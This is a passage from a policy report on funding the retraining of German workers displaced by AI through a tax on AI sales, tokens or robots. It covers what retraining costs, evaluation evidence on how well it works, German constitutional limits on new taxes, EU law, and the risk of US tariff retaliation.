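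The Qualifizierungsgeld has strict conditions. Structural change must create a training need for at least a fifth of the workforce, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. All but the smallest firms need an agreement with a union or works council, and the course must last more than 120 hours. The worker must also have a future at the same company, so the benefit would help an insurance clerk learn to check an AI system's decisions but not retrain as an electrician. Few firms seem to use it. The agency's 2025 accounts do not list it separately, and the line for other benefits, where it would most likely appear, came to €3.7 million.

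A full retraining costs far more than the course. In 2025 the agency spent €26.47 billion on unemployment benefit for an average of 999,000 recipients, or about €26,500 each, including the insurance contributions it pays for them. If a two-year course costs €20,000 (an assumption, since fees vary widely by occupation), the total per person is roughly:

| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Course | €20,000 |
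| Monthly supplement and exam bonuses | €6,100 |
| Unemployment benefit and insurance contributions | €53,000 |
| Total | €79,100 |

Someone who would otherwise have spent a year unemployed would have cost the agency €26,500 anyway, so the additional cost of retraining them is closer to €53,000. Without subtracting that €26,500, a 3 percent tax on AI platforms would pay for between 1,000 and 1,160 people to start retraining each year. Under Nahles's forecast, 53,000 people a year would lose their jobs. Retraining all of them would cost about €4.2 billion for each year's group, though many would need only a short course or none.

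Wildberger's party, the CDU, and its Bavarian sister party want a review of the agency's sharply higher spending on courses for the unemployed, according to *Union will Ausgaben für Weiterbildung von Arbeitslosen überprüfen* (2026). *CDU-Haushälter fordert Prüfung aller BA-Weiterbildungen* (2026) reports that the CDU budget expert Yannick Bury has asked the labor minister, Alexander Schweitzer of the SPD, to examine whether the courses make sense and succeed. The official unemployment count can't show whether the courses work, because it leaves out people in training. Faktenfackel's fact-check *Jouwatch* (2026) confirms that rule but rejects the claim that the agency funds courses only to improve the statistics.

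### What evaluations find

Retraining usually helps people find work, but the effect is modest and takes time to appear. A 2018 meta-analysis by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programs for unemployed people around the world. In the first year after a training course, participants were on average about 2 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people who had not taken part. After that the difference was nearly 7 points, which means about 7 of every 100 participants were in work because of the course.

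The gains were larger for women and the long-term unemployed and smaller for older people. Wage subsidies for private employers produced even larger gains after two years, though few studies followed participants that long. Most of the evaluations compared participants with similar non-participants instead of assigning people at random, so some of the measured effect could reflect differences in motivation.

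Michael Lechner, Ruth Miquel and Conny Wunsch used German records to compare unemployed West Germans who entered training in the early 1990s with people of similar age, education and work history who did not. They followed both groups for more than seven years. At first, every kind of program reduced employment because people in a classroom look less for work, which economists call the lock-in effect. This effect was largest for retraining courses of about two years, which kept people out of work longest. The effects took about four years to turn positive, but the long courses then raised employment by more than 10 percentage points, and the gain appeared to last.

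If 100 people take a €20,000 course and 10 more of them end up in work at €3,000 a month than would have without it, the additional contributions are €151,200 a year. At that rate, it takes about 13 years to recover the €2 million in fees. Income tax and saved benefits shorten the period, while the cost of supporting people during the course lengthens it. The calculation excludes any increase in participants' earnings compared with their previous jobs.

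The same three economists studied East Germany after reunification, when whole industries collapsed within a few years. Over eight years, training there also improved employment and earnings on average. But the longest programs did not help men. Many trained for construction jobs during a building boom, and demand collapsed after they qualified. The employment offices had badly misjudged which skills the economy would need. A government retraining office workers as electricians or heating engineers would run the same risk if robots started to compete for that work, as Gates expects in construction.

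Lechner and Wunsch found in later work that German training had larger effects when unemployment was high. Participants miss fewer job offers during the course at such times and may finish as the economy recovers. This is encouraging for 2026, when Germany has 580,000 more unemployed people than in 2022, mainly because of a weak economy. The finding would not apply if the jobs don't come back, as Gates forecasts.

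### Workers exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), a working paper by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, examines whether training still raises the earnings of people whose occupations AI can affect. It covers 1.6 million periods of training in American public programs between 2012 and 2023, and compares trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained, but about 25 percent less than trainees from less exposed ones.

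Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. This gives some support to Wildberger's idea of moving people into work that depends less on AI. But most participants had low incomes, and most of the training took place before companies used today's AI, so the results don't cover an experienced programmer who loses a well-paid job in 2026.

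In early 2026, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre rated American occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job to AI, based on savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs. Nobody in the study had lost a job to AI, so the results show who may need help but not whether training would help them. A German program with money for a few thousand people would probably do better to start with clerks than with software engineers.

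### From the office into skilled trades and care

Wildberger's suggestion is realistic for some office workers, particularly younger ones who want a practical job. Germany has long had shortages in care and many trades. In 2018, Thomas Kruppe and Julia Lang compared German retraining by target occupation and found large differences, with health care among the better choices.

Retraining for care work can mean becoming a qualified nurse or a care assistant. Nurses train for three years, and from July 2025 the sector's minimum wage gave them at least €20.50 an hour, or about €3,460 a month for a 39-hour week, which is more than the €3,000 office job in the example. Care assistants need far less training, but their minimum was €16.10 an hour, or about €2,720 a month. The office worker would have to accept lower pay or train for three years, and the longer training would push the cost well above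 €79,100.

No large evaluation has followed office workers who lost their jobs to AI into these occupations. Existing studies mostly cover unemployed people who agreed to take a course, and people who can't lift patients or don't want to work on building sites would rarely have applied. The average gain would therefore probably shrink if the employment agency pushed a much wider group into the same jobs.

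Gates has a good point about older workers, though his example is a move in the opposite direction, from construction into elder care. A 55-year-old who completes a two-year course has about ten years left before the normal retirement age of 67. At the rate calculated above, contributions over that time would not repay even the course fees. A 35-year-old would have thirty years, enough for the training to pay off even with a slow start. Gates also questions whether the new job would be fulfilling, which employment records can't show.

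For many older employees, a shorter course for a different task at the same company makes more sense. Most German factory workers adjusted to robots this way, and the Qualifizierungsgeld supports such training, but the employer must still want to keep them. An older clerk whose department closes would benefit more from a wage subsidy that persuades another company to hire them, or from income support until retirement. Wildberger proposed neither, though income support would fall under the stronger safety net that Gates wants to fund.

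## Limits set by German law, EU law and trade with the United States

The German parliament can only introduce taxes of the kinds listed in the constitution, which assigns the revenue from each kind to the federation, the 16 states, the municipalities or several of them jointly. This restriction is a bigger obstacle to a tax on robots than to a tax on AI sales. American trade threats are a bigger obstacle to the tax on AI sales, because President Trump directs them at taxes on American technology companies.

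### The ruling on nuclear fuel

From 2011 to 2016 Germany taxed the fuel in nuclear reactors at €145 per gram. One operator loaded new fuel in 2011, paid about €96 million and sued. The finance court in Hamburg asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the tax was constitutional. On 13 April 2017, in case 2 BvL 6/13, the Constitutional Court declared the whole law void.

The government had presented the charge as a consumption tax, a kind of tax whose revenue mostly goes to the federation. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) explains in the official abstract of its decision that neither the federation nor the states may freely invent taxes, because otherwise nobody would know who was entitled to the revenue and people could face an unpredictable variety of taxes. A consumption tax is meant to reach private spending, as the tobacco tax does even though the manufacturer pays it. Nuclear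 fuel is a means of production, and *Das Scheitern der Kernbrennstoffsteuer* (2017), a law journal article on the ruling, notes that private consumers can't obtain it. The court therefore concluded that the charge was not a consumption tax.

The court saw no reason to limit its decision to the future, so the state had to refund about €6.3 billion. *The Federal Constitutional Court and the nuclear fuel tax* (2017), a newsletter from the law firm Gleiss Lutz, expected the state to owe interest as well. A later case concerned €54.7 million that one operator had paid in 2016. The court found that the constitution did not require interest, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint seeking payment of interest* (2022). An AI tax could also be struck down and have to be refunded. If it raised €92 million a year and this happened after six years, the state would owe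 €552 million that it had already spent on courses.

Two of the judges, Peter Huber and Peter Müller, agreed that the law was void but rejected the majority's main reason. They would have let the federation create new kinds of tax with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, which had not approved this law. An AI tax would then mainly need political support, whereas the majority's view requires a constitutional amendment for any tax that fits no existing kind, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The governing parties won 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag in 2025, 92 short of the 420 required, and adding the Greens' 85 seats would not close the gap.

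### Robots, tokens and AI sales

The nuclear fuel decision does not deal with AI or robots, so applying it to them is an inference. Industrial robots seem most similar to nuclear fuel, because households don't buy them and a yearly charge on each one would tax a pure means of production. A slower write-off would avoid this problem, because it only changes how companies calculate their taxable profit, and taxes on profit are on the list. Germany could therefore act on Gates's complaint about the write-off much more easily than it could adopt his robot tax.

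A token tax could more easily count as a consumption tax because private customers buy tokens too. In 2004 the Constitutional Court rejected complaints from cold-storage companies and hauliers against higher taxes on electricity and fuel, although these were inputs to their businesses. A token tax on everybody would resemble the electricity tax, while one on companies alone would resemble the nuclear fuel tax. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing only private customers, which has the best chance of qualifying as a consumption tax but leaves out every employer who replaces staff.

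Even then, lawyers could object that consumption taxes traditionally apply to goods and that AI is a service. A consumption tax also fits Wildberger's aim poorly, because the court expects the seller of a taxed product to be able to pass the tax on to the consumer, and he wanted AI companies to bear the cost.

A tax on AI sales might instead count as a turnover tax, whose revenue the federation, states and municipalities share, or as a transaction tax, such as the tax on house purchases. The constitution gives the revenue from most transaction taxes to the states. If the AI tax were classed as a transaction tax, the 16 states could receive the revenue even if the federal government had pushed for the tax, while the Federal Employment Agency would still pay for retraining.

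Energy lawyers have looked for ways around the 2017 decision. Stiftung Umweltenergierecht (2017), a research foundation for energy law, studied carbon pricing and concluded that Germany could not tax carbon dioxide directly but could vary the electricity tax according to how producers generated the power. Applying this method to robots would mean taxing products such as washing machines according to how many robots built them, and no tax office could check that number for imports.

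### A levy reserved for retraining

Tax revenue normally goes into the general budget, and parliament decides each year what to spend it on. Parliament can reserve a tax for one purpose by law, but a later parliament can change that law. When Germany raised its energy taxes in 1999, the government used most of the money to hold down pension contributions.

A special levy (*Sonderabgabe*) works differently. It charges a particular group for a particular task, and the money is tied to that task. Because such levies bypass the constitution's list of taxes, the Constitutional Court allows them only as exceptions. In decisions since 1980 it has developed these tests:

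1. The levy must serve a specific purpose beyond raising money.
2. The people or companies who pay must form a group with common interests that set it apart from the general public.
3. The group must be closer to the purpose than other taxpayers are, so that it has a special responsibility to pay.
4. The state must spend the money mainly in the group's interest.
5. The government must document the levy in its budget papers and regularly check whether it is still justified.

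In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a surcharge on electricity bills that supported German coal mining. It held that taxes should pay for a secure energy supply, because nearly everyone uses electricity and a secure supply matters to the whole country. In 2003 the court upheld levies on care homes and home-care services that funded the training of elder-care nurses. The companies that paid the levies needed those nurses.

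Wildberger's plan would probably fail the fourth test, because AI companies would pay to train carers and electricians, while care homes and building firms would get the staff. The third test is doubtful too, since the employer decides whether to replace a worker. A levy on AI companies would have a better chance if it paid for courses in using AI, because those courses create customers for the companies, but it would do less for people whose occupation disappears.

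A levy on all employers is easier to defend because employers as a group benefit from a trained workforce. In 1980 the court accepted in principle a charge on employers to fund apprenticeships, although it struck down that law because the Bundesrat had not consented. But German businesses would then pay for retraining, including those that use no AI, whereas Wildberger had wanted the winners to pay.

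Another precedent is relevant to Gates's wish to slow the replacement of workers. Employers with at least 20 workers must give 5 percent of their jobs to severely disabled people or pay a charge, which the court upheld in 1981. Because the charge is partly meant to make employers hire, the court did not apply its usual test of group benefit. A charge on employers who replace people might rely on the same reasoning. The argument has a serious gap, though, because the disability charge enforces an existing duty to hire, and no German law obliges an employer to prefer a person to a machine. Gates's "Human Reserved" idea would create such a duty, but only for the jobs on its list.

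### What EU law forbids

EU countries may not run a second value-added tax beside the common one. The EU's Court of Justice applies this ban only to a national tax that has all four of these features: it applies generally to goods and services, it is proportional to their price, sellers owe it at every stage of production and distribution, and each business deducts what it paid at earlier stages, so that the final consumer bears the tax.

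An AI revenue tax is outside the ban because it covers a single kind of product. It would stay outside even if parliament let businesses deduct the tax on the AI they buy, as they do with VAT. There is also a precedent for the value-added levy, although it seems more likely to breach the ban. In 2006 the court upheld an Italian regional tax that companies pay on their yearly net value added, calculated from their accounts. Such a tax isn't proportional to the price of each sale, and a company can't be sure of passing it on to consumers.

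Discrimination is the more serious issue for Wildberger's idea, since a tax with a high revenue threshold would fall mostly on American groups. Two rulings of 3 March 2020, on complaints by the Hungarian subsidiaries of Vodafone and Tesco, make it much easier to defend. Hungary had taxed the turnover of telecom companies and retailers at rates that rose with size:

| Yearly turnover of a telecom company | Tax rate on that part |
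|---|---|
| Up to 500 million forints | 0% |
| 500 million to 5 billion forints | 4.5% |
| Above 5 billion forints | 6.5% |

The top rate for retailers was 2.5 percent, on turnover above 100 billion forints. Foreign owners controlled most of the companies in the top bands, and both complainants called this hidden discrimination. The court disagreed. It held that turnover is a neutral measure and a reasonable sign of what a company can afford to pay, even if the largest companies in a market happen to be foreign. In the Vodafone case it also found that the telecom tax wasn't a second VAT, because companies did not owe it at every stage and could not deduct it. A year later the court ruled that similar taxes in Poland and Hungary were not illegal state aid to small companies.

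These rulings would help Germany defend a threshold of €750 million. But a law that exempted Mistral or Black Forest Labs by name, or because they are European, would be much harder to justify, since American AI companies sell in Europe through subsidiaries in Ireland that have the same rights as other EU companies. In 2014 the court had objected to an earlier Hungarian retail tax that added up the sales of companies in the same group, because this mainly disadvantaged foreign chains. Lawyers could repeat that argument against a threshold based on a group's worldwide revenue. On the same day as the Vodafone and Tesco rulings, the court accepted that Google had to register in Hungary for an advertising tax, but it rejected fines for late registration that could reach a billion forints within days.

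A tax that complies with EU law can still be invalid under German law. The Court of Justice upheld Germany's nuclear fuel tax in 2015, but the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in 2017.

### American threats over digital taxes

Canada was the first to give way, in June 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the repeal of its digital services tax to smooth trade relations with Washington, according to *签了协议也没用* (龙, 2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against any country that moved to tax or regulate American technology companies. He threatened Britain over its tax in April 2026, and French wine and champagne with a 100 percent tariff in June, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) on the business news service Yicai.

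The widest threat came on 26 June 2026, when Trump announced that any country imposing a digital tax would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, whatever trade deals it had signed (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). The EU had just agreed to a deal that caps American tariffs on most of its exports at 15 percent but does not mention digital taxes. The European Commission replied that it would defend its right to make its own rules.

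Trump's power to impose such a tariff is limited. The Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs, which relied on emergency powers. His officials now use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation and a finding that a foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. In July Trump said he would open an investigation of the EU. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) attributes this to fines on companies such as Google, not to taxes. In November the US Trade Representative found fault with manufacturing in 14 economies because of overcapacity (USTR, 2026). *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (Financial News, 2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

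As far as news coverage shows, the United States had not imposed a tariff specifically over a digital tax by early December 2026. Britain and France still collect theirs. A German finance minister would still have to take the threat seriously. Germany exported goods worth about €161 billion to the United States in 2024. One additional percentage point of tariff on those goods would come to €1.6 billion, more than 17 times the €92 million that a 3 percent tax on AI platforms might raise. American buyers would pay some of this, but if German exporters bore as little as 6 percent of it, they would lose more than the tax brought in. Those exporters include carmakers and machine builders, which are not in the industry being taxed.

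### Where Germany's platform levy stands

Wolfram Weimer, Germany's federal commissioner for culture and media, suggested a charge on large online platforms in 2025, with a possible rate of 10 percent. The Munich Eye's *German Government Proposes Platform Levy and European Acquisition of TikTok* still listed it among the government's initiatives in July 2026, but *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) describes it as no more than a vague announcement. When Rudl asked for details for the news site netzpolitik.org, Weimer's spokeswoman declined to give any because the government was still discussing the matter internally. If Weimer wants the money for journalism, a special levy would face the same objection as Wildberger's retraining plan, since the platforms would pay and other companies would benefit.

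Weimer has got further with a separate bill on film and television. It would require streaming services, and broadcasters with their own video-on-demand service, to invest part of their turnover in European and German productions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Investitionsabgabe für Streamingdienste und TV-Sender* (2026). The companies would spend the money themselves, so the requirement would not be a tax. A similar duty on AI companies to pay for training would not have to fit the constitution's list of taxes, but it would still need to treat the companies fairly, and EU law could obstruct it. The Commission has obstructed the streaming bill, according to Rudl's *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (2026).

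The German government has meanwhile turned its attention to the EU's draft for a 3 percent digital tax. The tax would cover groups with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in the EU. Under the draft, the EU institutions should agree on a directive in 2027 if possible. Germany used to resist such taxes, partly to avoid angering Trump, but Rudl cites reports that it has recently been open to this one. He also quotes Siegfried Mureșan, a budget negotiator for the European Parliament, who thinks American trade threats have become less likely since Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections. The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "broad support" for the tax.

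All 27 governments have to agree to a joint EU tax, and Chancellor Merz left the November summit early because he wanted deeper cuts to the EU budget. A joint tax would be safer for Germany than a national one because Trump could not single Germany out as easily, and because the German constitution expressly provides for levies within the European framework. But the money would go to the EU budget, so none of it would be set aside for retraining German workers.

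### A tax on American sellers or on all AI use

American retaliation is a greater danger than the German constitution to a tax on large AI sellers, but the reverse is true for a tax on companies' use of AI or robots. The ratings in the table are inferences from the rulings and threats described above.

| Tax | German constitution | EU law | American retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales, large sellers only | Possible, but the states might receive the money | Low risk | High risk |
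| Tokens, all customers | Uncertain | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Tokens, companies only | High risk, as with nuclear fuel | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Robots | Highest risk | Low risk | Low risk |

Taxing robots is the safest option for trade with the United States because many robots come from manufacturers such as KUKA in Augsburg or Fanuc in Japan. Taxing all tokens would be riskier because American companies sell most of the AI that Germans pay for. Those companies would owe most of the tax, or lose sales if their customers owed it. Germany could at least show that it treated every provider alike.

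That defense depends on dropping the revenue threshold. The Court of Justice accepts a threshold as neutral, but in 2019 American trade officials found France's digital tax discriminatory, partly because its thresholds covered American companies and excluded most French ones. Without a threshold, the tax would also fall on German start-ups such as Black Forest Labs.

A US tariff could also come sooner than a court ruling against the tax. More than six years passed between the start of the nuclear fuel tax and the ruling that ended it, and the state could use the money until then. A tariff could follow within months of a Section 301 investigation, before an AI tax had funded its first two-year retraining course.
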